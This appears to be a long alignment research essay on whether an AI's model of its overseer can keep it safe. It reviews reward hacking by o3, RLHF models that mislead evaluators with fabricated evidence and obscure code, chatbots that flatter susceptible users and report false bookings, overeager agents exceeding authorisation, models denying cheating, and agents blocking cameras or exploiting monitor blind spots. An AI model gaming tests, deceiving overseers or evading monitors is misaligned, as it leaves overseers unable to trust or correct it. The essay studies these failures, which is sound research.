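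Demski had described a similar difficulty in teaching an AI what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled. The definition "whatever the people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. More examples of the same kind can't rule it out, since that would require an example labelled both as building a bridge and as not building one. Demski tentatively suggests having people classify invented cases, including worlds that contain bridges but nobody to label them. For honesty, we could ask Hugh in advance about a lie that he would never discover. He could say that he disapproves of it, even though he would be pleased in the imagined case. But the AI must be able to present such cases in terms Hugh understands, and Demski expects that to be a hard problem too.

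Byrnes also considers whether the AI might learn real honesty first and manipulation only later, so that engineers could stop its learning in between and keep the good motive. He doubts it would learn them in that order.

Byrnes now prefers the desire-first path. Engineers would make the AI dislike confusion and delight in understanding. It would come to admire people who share these feelings, and then take pride in finding out the truth and telling others. The AI would still want approval from real people, but Byrnes hopes its honesty wouldn't depend only on Hugh's reactions. He calls a truth-seeking AI of this kind his favourite plan. He expects it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse, including corrigibility in Christiano's sense, which he considers harder to achieve and less useful.

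This gives up much of the hope that Hugh's approval could make Arthur honest, though not the idea of pride itself. Byrnes is also unsure about the mechanism behind the desire-first path. He thinks it may depend on a kind of cross-talk in the brain between a person's own feelings and their thoughts about other people's feelings. He also voices a pessimistic view that the whole arrangement is a Rube Goldberg machine.

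### Three ways an imagined overseer can fail

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, had already described what can go wrong with an inner overseer in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He lists flaws that might stay hidden while engineers test an AI and emerge once it has learned much more. Three of them concern an agent that seeks approval from someone it imagines, and he illustrates them with human psychology.

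The imagined overseer may stay too crude to handle complicated situations as the agent becomes more intelligent, and the agent can then easily make excuses to it and win arguments against it. If the Hugh that Arthur imagines knows only that lying is wrong, Arthur can persuade him that a misleading chart is fine because every number in it is correct. Gillen implies that he does this sort of thing himself. Christiano's point that even a crude model would object to killing Hugh still holds if Arthur describes the plan to the model plainly, but an agent looking for an excuse will describe it some other way.

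Or the agent may consult the overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. A young doctor might ask herself what her old teacher would say about a difficult case, but do so less often as she comes to know more than he does. Gillen suspects he does something like this himself. An agent that came to know more than its overseer about every subject would stop asking altogether. Christiano's rule applies to every action, however much Arthur knows, so an agent that really followed it would avoid this failure. But if Arthur learned to respect Hugh's judgement because Hugh was usually right, it may stop doing so once it knows more than Hugh.

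A reader asked why an agent could not warn people while a problem was still developing. Gillen replied that most of the changes he had in mind happen too abruptly, for example when someone realises that a habit no longer serves a purpose. He allowed that an AI overtaking its overseer might be different, because this would probably happen gradually and the AI might feel obliged to say so while it still cared about the overseer's opinion.

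Imagining the overseer in more detail would help with the crude overseer, but it creates the third failure. If Arthur imagines Hugh precisely enough to know his biases and blind spots, it can do things Hugh would reject on reflection, as long as he wouldn't notice them. Alex could trick his idol in the same way, but in Byrnes's story he doesn't, because the Hugh he imagines knows everything Alex is thinking, including that the plan is a trick. Gillen's agent imagines a Hugh who sees only what the real Hugh would see. How much the imagined Hugh can see matters more than how detailed he is, and training on the real Hugh's reactions favours an imagined Hugh with the same blind spots, since the real Hugh never reacts to a trick he has missed.

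## Which judgements of the overseer are easy to predict

Christiano's case for a crude model of the overseer depends on Hugh's most important judgements being objectively easy to predict, but Yudkowsky thinks they only look easy to humans. Christiano's comparison in *Corrigibility* between recognising deception and inventing it supports his case less than it seems to, because a predictor could find recognising deception far easier and still miss one case in ten.

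They also disagree about what happens as an AI becomes more intelligent. An Arbital article that Christiano attributes to Yudkowsky warns that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano wants corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons in the first place, so he doesn't expect the agent to treat it as a principle to reconsider. Tests on present models cannot resolve this disagreement. They also cannot show that a judgement is easy for every possible mind to predict, since language models learn from so much human writing that they may share whatever advantage humans have. But they can show how well the machines that people actually build predict particular judgements.

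Some judgements are much harder to predict than others. Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to tidy up his files. Arthur can be almost certain that Hugh would object if Arthur published his bank details. It is harder to predict whether Hugh would approve of deleting old drafts, because that depends on what he meant by "tidy up". Hugh himself may not know whether, after thinking about it for an afternoon, he would want to keep the diary he wrote at fifteen.

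### Plainly harmful actions

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write programs and run commands on a user's computer. These agents normally ask for permission before doing anything risky, and users soon tire of answering. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each added a second model that decides for the user whether to allow the agent's proposed action, much like Arthur's overseer model.

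OpenAI's automatic reviewer decides whether the company's coding agent, Codex, may act outside a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested it on invented cases in which hostile text had led the agent to run an outsider's code, reveal secrets or upload data. The reviewer denied 99.3% of these actions. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. The paper says that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed actions because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from disagreement about what counts as serious harm.

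Auto mode, Anthropic's equivalent for its agent Claude Code, let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data to outsiders, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks for measuring reward hacking, a language model judge was also highly effective at spotting cheating in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests of the agent's programs improved detection only slightly.

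These results support Christiano on plain harms, since general-purpose models recognise most of them without studying the particular user. But the reviewers only judge actions that another system proposes, whereas Arthur would use its overseer model to search for the highest-rated action. With a 5.7% miss rate, that model would rate about six in every hundred such leaks as acceptable. The miss rate also depends on who chooses the test cases. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

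### What the user has authorised

The overseer's judgement is harder to predict when the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and gives examples from its incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

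Auto mode reviews actions in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about the case at length and may allow it.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Share of them allowed | Share of acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
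| Anthropic, both stages | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic attacks by outsiders | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, while OpenAI counted only user-approved requests to leave the restricted area. Anthropic's 17% is also based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Still, both reviewers made more mistakes about overeager help than about plain attacks.

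In most of auto mode's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite part of the project's history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

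Anthropic also tested a version that received only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A general idea of what people dislike may be enough to recognise a dangerous command, but predicting whether a particular user wants it now requires knowing what that user has said. Arthur therefore needs a better model of Hugh to predict what Hugh would permit in everyday cases than to predict that he would object to being robbed.

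Low error rates can also mislead when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is overeager. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would block 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 of the acceptable ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic makes these mistakes less disruptive by telling the agent why the classifier blocked an action and letting it look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the agent stops and defers to the user.

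Predicting in advance what a task will require is harder still. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that decide which permissions to give an agent for a task. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, while Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%. RoBERTa-large also granted permissions that tasks didn't need. When these errors were weighted by severity, permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the excess. An average accuracy would not show this concentration.

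Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what users intended, which fits Christiano's expectation that smarter agents will predict their overseers better. But they give no figures for the improvement, so it is unclear whether the gap between the easier judgement and the harder one is narrowing.

### Clicks as a record of approval

All these percentages depend on what counts as the right answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to distrust users' actual approvals as the standard. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, so a predictor that always answered "approve" would be right 97% of the time and would never stop anything.

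In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed.

A perfect predictor of the testers' clicks would have approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode did much better because it mostly disagreed with the testers, matching their decisions in only 247 cases. The testers erred as Hugh does when he hurriedly approves a dangerous action that he would reject on reflection. If Arthur trains on such clicks, predicting them more accurately makes Arthur less safe.

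The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. But Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

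The 89% also measures agreement with the study's designers about what is dangerous. Most testers would probably agree with the designers if someone pointed out the command, but they were not asked. OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate has a different weakness, because it measures how often the reviewer allowed actions that users had approved, and those users may not have read the actions carefully.

Disagreement between people limits the accuracy of any predictor that serves many users. If 70% of careful reviewers would approve an action and 30% would reject it, no model can predict a randomly chosen reviewer's answer more than 70% of the time. A model with information about the individual reviewer can do better, and Anthropic lets users specify which places they trust, which actions the classifier should block and which exceptions it should allow. Arthur has only one overseer and could learn that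 overseer's opinions.

But Hugh may judge the same action differently at different times. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If Hugh tires in the same way, some of the variation in his ratings comes from fatigue rather than from differences between the actions. Arthur could learn to predict the effect of fatigue too, but that wouldn't help him predict what Hugh would think when rested.

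Careful reviewers also find some cases hard to classify. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that tried to read the answers to a programming contest when no answers were there. METR counted this as cheating but was not sure that it was. It left another task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models were breaking a rule on purpose or had forgotten it.

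### What Hugh would think after long reflection

These systems decide whether to allow a command now, and none of them predicts what a user would conclude after hours of thought. To measure how accurate such predictions are, someone would have to record Arthur's prediction, let Hugh spend the afternoon on the decision with good information and assistants, and compare his conclusion with the prediction. Christiano's version of reflection is short enough to make this possible, at least for a small sample.

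The closest thing to evidence in Anthropic's data is that users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, though a plan may simply contain more to object to. If Anthropic is right, a model that learned from approvals of commands would underestimate how often Hugh objects when he pays attention.

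Reflection may also fail to produce the right answer, a concern Wei Dai raised in a comment on evhub's (2019) post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*. Christiano wants the agent to respect Hugh's wish to stay in control, but people can be wrong about what being in control means. If Hugh changes his mind because of an argument he read on the internet or heard from his AI, he may have lost control without realising it. He may also fail to recognise a valuable resource, and so have no wish to acquire it.

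If Hugh still believed after a long afternoon that he was in control, Arthur could predict this perfectly and go on influencing him. It would then be easy to predict whether Hugh would say he is being misled, but hard to predict whether his answer is right. Christiano's claim about objective ease concerns whether someone is actually being misled, while an approval-directed agent acts on Hugh's opinion about that. Hugh's opinion matches the truth for obvious lies, but it may not for the well-meant but biased explanation of moral philosophy that Dai described in the earlier discussion.

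Dai also worried that Hugh's AI would be limited to Hugh's understanding of which resources and forms of control matter in the long run, while competing AIs might act on a superhuman understanding.

### Models that know the user would object

Predicting disapproval does not help if the agent does not act on the prediction. METR tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on tasks in software development and AI research, and found that it often cheated to raise its score. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but its code found the answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. When METR then asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

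The boat in the racing game circled to collect points without any information about what its designers wanted, but ignorance does not explain why o3 cheated. On one task, METR told the model to solve it in the intended way, or not to cheat, and these instructions made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although the scenario was contrived and o3 may not have believed it.

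In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the general set of tasks, but in every run on one of the AI research problems. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research problems because it could read the whole scoring program there, though those problems may also have been harder. *EvilGenie* also records explicit reward hacking by Codex and Claude Code.

This result supports Christiano's claim about prediction more than it supports the hope that good prediction will make a model safe. If o3 had chosen its plans by the user's predicted approval, and had predicted as well while planning as it did when METR asked, it would have rejected the plan to cheat. It apparently learned in training to pursue high scores instead, and did so despite knowing what the user wanted. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence that an agent which really followed Christiano's rule would cheat. It does show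 that a model can predict its overseer's judgements adequately without being an approval-directed agent, so engineers would also have to make the model choose its actions by those predictions.

On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently said that its cheating was in line with what the user wanted. An agent with the same beliefs that followed the rule faithfully would have cheated on those tasks. METR also asked only after o3 had produced a plan, and its question drew attention to the user's intention. An agent has to make the same prediction unprompted, for every option it considers.

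How often models exceed their users' authorisation can change quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI tested models on difficult or impossible tasks where they might do this. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

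Later that month, OpenAI scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authority and one about reporting what it had done.

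A newer model can respect the limits of a task less reliably than an older one, even when the older one has a perfect score on a test of whether it respects them. OpenAI had already warned in the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. As evhub points out, verifying a model from its behaviour alone would require testing every input.

But this is weak evidence against Christiano's expectation about smarter agents, because the reported results only show what GPT-6.1 Astra did. It may have misjudged what its users would allow, or it may have known they wouldn't allow the action and gone ahead, as o3 did. To tell which, OpenAI would have to ask it to predict, before it acts, whether its users would allow the action. If the prediction is wrong, a better model of the overseer would help. If it is right, the engineers already have the model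 of the overseer that Christiano's rule requires, but they still need an agent that follows the rule.

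## Whether a better model of the overseer also makes the overseer easier to fool

Suppose engineers build Arthur, an agent that follows Christiano's rule, and its model of its overseer, Hugh, becomes very accurate. Whether this makes Arthur safer depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts the rating Hugh will actually give, it also predicts his mistakes, and Arthur will prefer actions that merely look good to Hugh. A perfect predictor of what Hugh would approve of on reflection would not have this problem, but engineers have no ready supply of reflective ratings to train it on.

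In this case, the overseer model correctly predicts Hugh's rating of an action, but Hugh himself overrates it. Turner raised a separate problem, in which a wide search finds actions that the model overrates.

### Two payroll programs

Suppose Hugh wants a program to calculate his staff's wages, and Arthur can offer him one of two. The sound program looks clumsy but works. The flawed one is tidy and passes every check Hugh thinks of, but it underpays anyone who changes jobs mid-month. If Hugh were in a hurry, he would rate the sound program 0.7 and the flawed one 0.9. After studying them for an afternoon, he would rate the sound program 0.9 and the flawed one 0.1.

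Arthur starts with a crude model of the overseer, which has learned that Hugh likes programs that work. It rates the flawed program as slightly less likely to work, so it predicts 0.6 for the sound program and 0.4 for the flawed one. Training then moves these predictions in a straight line towards one of the two targets.

| Share of the initial error removed | Hurried rating: sound | Hurried rating: flawed | Reflective rating: sound | Reflective rating: flawed |
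|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the target is the hurried rating, Arthur switches to the flawed program once training has removed half of the error. The engineers would see steady progress, because the average error on Hugh's recorded ratings falls from 0.3 to 0. But the switch lowers the value of Arthur's choice from 0.9 to 0.1 by Hugh's considered standard. Arthur never switches if the target is the reflective rating.

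The crude model did well here because it started from a sensible idea of what Hugh wants. If it had started from how tidy a program looks, Arthur would have chosen the flawed program from the beginning, and better predictions of hurried ratings would not have changed that choice.

Christiano describes a more extreme version in an Arbital article. If Arthur learns from real ratings, it has an incentive to choose actions that distort Hugh's judgement as soon as he looks at them. The incentive applies only to actions Hugh sees, but some safety researchers consider it reason enough to reject the approach.

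### What the camera shows

After founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano returned to the difference between the truth and what a person would conclude. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge the forecast footage, and the AI looks for actions that lead to footage they would like. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

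The predictor has to take tampering into account to forecast the footage from a tampered camera, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside it. Christiano and colleagues consider training a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

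This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" answers by converting what the predictor has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions. Both give the same answers on the training cases. If a stronger AI finds a way to tamper with the camera that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

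Ordinary training data can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator if all the labels are correct, and mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, which is the wrong one to learn. If people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, the human simulator gets a perfect score by reproducing all 50 mistakes, while the direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels.

Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator. They look for a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so they reject any strategy that has a plausible way to fail. They also consider extra cameras inadequate, because a clever enough plan might defeat every camera. They think something has already gone wrong if people need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

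ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to favour the direct translator by rewarding reporters if their answers are hard to predict, or if their answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator ignores most of that state, so its answers should vary less. But a dishonest reporter can earn the same reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the footage, then answering as if that situation were real. ARC has since included in its research plan an optional tool to check whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the vault, such a tool might detect that the footage shows a diamond for a different reason than usual.

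An overseer model trained on Hugh's ratings is a human simulator by design, because it predicts what Hugh would conclude. Predicting the rating he would give after reflection helps only if reflection would give him the missing facts. It might not, since he could study the doctored footage for an afternoon and still approve.

### What Hugh would have to know

In the example of the two boxes, Hugh had to know everything Arthur knew. Christiano calls the problem of meeting this condition "informed oversight". Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that the problem is hard even if Hugh is more intelligent than Arthur, because Arthur may have had thoughts that Hugh has not.

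Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and Hugh asks Arthur to fill in ten squares that belong to one of them. Arthur solves the whole puzzle and writes down ten squares. Hugh can solve the puzzle too, but he will probably find a different solution, so he still won't know whether Arthur's squares are right. This case is easy to fix because Arthur can show Hugh the rest of his solution and has a strong incentive to do so.

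Suppose Hugh wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but he can't detect the messages. He has to rate all the pictures alike, so Arthur gains nothing by leaving messages out. Arthur could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Hugh needs the agent that proposes an action to also give him the arguments against it.

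The overseer could ask the model. This worked when METR asked o3 about its plan to cheat, but later models have been less willing to admit cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. These denials don't show that the models are human simulators, because a model may have learned which answers people like, or it may not have kept track of what it did.

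Hugh could also read Arthur's reasoning along with the proposed action. He can do this only if he understands how Arthur thinks and the reasoning is visible. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Or Hugh could reward Arthur for informative explanations as well as for good actions. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this breaks down when a good explanation would lower the rating. The payroll programs show why. Suppose a full confession of the flaw scores 1 for informativeness, an evasive explanation scores 0, and an honest account of the sound program scores 0.1, because there is little to reveal. Hugh multiplies this score by a weight w and adds it to his rating:

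- sound program, explained honestly: 0.7 + 0.1w
- flawed program, explained evasively: 0.9
- flawed program, with a confession: 0.1 + w

Arthur offers the flawed program whatever the value of w, hiding the flaw if w is below 0.8 and confessing it if w is above 0.8. The confession at least lets Hugh reject the program, but Arthur is now choosing actions because there is something interesting to say about them. A comment on the Arbital page also predicts this side effect.

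### Wrong answers that people accept

Researchers have seen language models learn to exploit human judgement in experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

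| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot site | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

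Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. The reading model made up more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. The evaluators did not get lazier, and the programmers spent slightly longer on each program, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 before training.

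The programming reward is the closest thing here to Arthur's overseer model. Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The program's actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts. The simple tests therefore predicted human approval better than correctness did, and training on them taught the model to write wrong programs that people accepted. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong.

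The evaluators' time limits probably made them easier to mislead, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits or the evaluators' skill. The researchers also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model.

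### Learning whom to flatter

An agent that knows whose approval it needs can adapt to that person's weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked it when the chatbot encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model had behaved well before training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the drug use and reporting bookings it had never made.

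Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible and had the rest give sensible ratings. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from what it knew of their characters. It encouraged the susceptible users to do harmful things and gave everyone else good advice. A check of 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

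Williams and colleagues say that the simulated users in this experiment sometimes behaved unrealistically. But they also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. Arthur, by contrast, has one overseer and studies him closely. If Hugh gets careless when he is tired, Arthur would offer him the sound program in the morning but the flawed one at night.

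In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

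Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the model, then started to withdraw it three days later. The company now treats problems of this kind as grounds for stopping a release.

The episode is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments are, because OpenAI changed several things at once and never publicly tested the new reward on its own. But unlike in the experiments, the users were real, and the company checked the model using the same kind of hurried approval that had helped to train it.

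### Better judges and what they cost

Christiano's own remedy is to give Hugh assistants who look for faults. In the payroll example, suppose an assistant finds the flaw with probability p, and Hugh then lowers his rating from 0.9 to 0.1. The flawed program's expected rating is

0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p,

which is below the sound program's 0.7 as soon as p is above one quarter. An assistant that misses most flaws can therefore still keep Arthur honest, as long as Arthur cannot tell which flaws it will miss. If Arthur learns to predict the assistant perfectly, it will choose a flaw that the assistant always overlooks, and the expected rating goes back to 0.9. Arthur's ignorance of its judges was protecting Hugh.

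Williams and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the second model did not flag as harmful. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to change its behaviour. Assistants also take time and money, and Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

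Another possibility is to show Hugh the consequences before he gives his rating. In *RLHS* (2025), a chatbot advises a user on what to buy, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator then rates the advice. A chatbot rated immediately can get a higher rating by giving the user false hopes, but the simulation lets the evaluator learn whether the item was any good. Simulated payslips could expose the flawed payroll program in the same way, if the simulation included someone who changed jobs mid-month. This method needs an accurate simulator, and a simulator that shows only what Hugh would see has the same weakness as the camera in the vault. The method also bases approval on outcomes, which brought back hacking in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

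Engineers could instead train the overseer model on Hugh's careful ratings. If they mix these with his hurried ones, the model learns an average. When a fraction c of the ratings are careful, that average is 0.7 + 0.2c for the sound program and 0.9 − 0.8c for the flawed one, so Arthur prefers the sound program only if more than one rating in five is careful. They would do better to record which ratings were careful and have the model predict only those.

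Careful ratings take a lot of time, however. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models hardly improved with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If each comparison took Hugh an afternoon, 2,000 would take him about eight working years. A present-day model that already has a lot of information about people might need far fewer, but the predictor would still have to generalise from a small sample to every action Arthur might consider.

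Extra time may not be enough either. One of the reading models learned from the ratings of people who had no time limit, and its accuracy still barely improved. Christiano expects that Hugh could in practice spend about a week on a decision, with help from AI assistants, but leaves open whether Hugh would then know enough. A week would probably be enough for Hugh to find the flaw in the payroll program, but it might not be enough for him to judge the vault footage correctly unless he somehow learned about the camera.

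## Whether a weak overseer model leaves the agent idle or makes it harmful

If better predictions of a hurried Hugh can make Arthur more dangerous, worse predictions might do less harm. Christiano thought a poor model of Hugh would mostly make Arthur inert. The most direct evidence comes from a small grid world in the MONA paper, in which Farquhar and colleagues deliberately degraded the approval signal.

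### Blocking the camera

The game, called Camera Dropbox, has a 4×4 board with two blocks and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one block into the hole. A camera points at the hole and ends the game when it detects a block going in. The agent scores 1 point for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. It can cheat by pushing one block in front of the camera, which lets it push both blocks into the hole and score nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1.

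To simulate an overseer's forecasts, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how well an ideal player, who pushes in only one block, would do from each position. They then added random noise to the forecasts and varied how many steps ahead the agent considered. With exact forecasts, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single block as intended, while agents with long horizons cheated by blocking the camera. Noise made the one-step agent fail more often. A longer horizon compensated for this, and even with a lot of noise, some horizon let the agent do the task well without cheating. They computed each agent's best choices exactly, so the failures came from the forecasts and not from too little training.

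The scoring explains why noise produces failure first. With exact forecasts, a move that brings a block one step closer to the hole scores only 0.01 more than a wasted move. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost completely hides that difference, so the agent wanders. The same noise hardly affects the choice between getting a block in and never doing so, because those outcomes differ by more than a point. Noise would likewise make Arthur idle if Hugh rated harmful actions far below dull ones, but not if the ratings were as close as in the bridge example.

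One result suggests that a bad overseer model can do harm rather than just fail to help. When the experimenters removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval. Presumably the noise overrated some of the positions in which a block hid the hole from the camera, which gave the agent a reason to reach them.

### A learned overseer in the same game

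Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, from March 2026, replaces the calculated forecasts with a learned model. Two simple classifiers estimate how likely a move is to belong to intended play and to cheating. The difference between the two estimates is the approval, which replaces the game's own score in training. This is closer to Arthur's situation, because nobody can calculate Hugh's approval exactly.

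| Training | Games with cheating | Games played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, published reference run | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| One-step, exact approval, published reference run | 0% | 99.9% |
| One-step, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned model looks like a clear case of harmless failure. The agent never cheated, and it apparently achieved nothing in about 88% of games. Its average true score of −0.363 is consistent with this, because an agent that wanders until the time limit loses 0.5.

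But the agent had very little training. Heath trained agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best run had 1,536 steps, or about thirty full-length games. Blocking the camera and then pushing in both blocks takes more skill than pushing in one block, which this agent rarely did. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of the results also come from single runs. With longer training, the agent might have learned either the task or the cheat.

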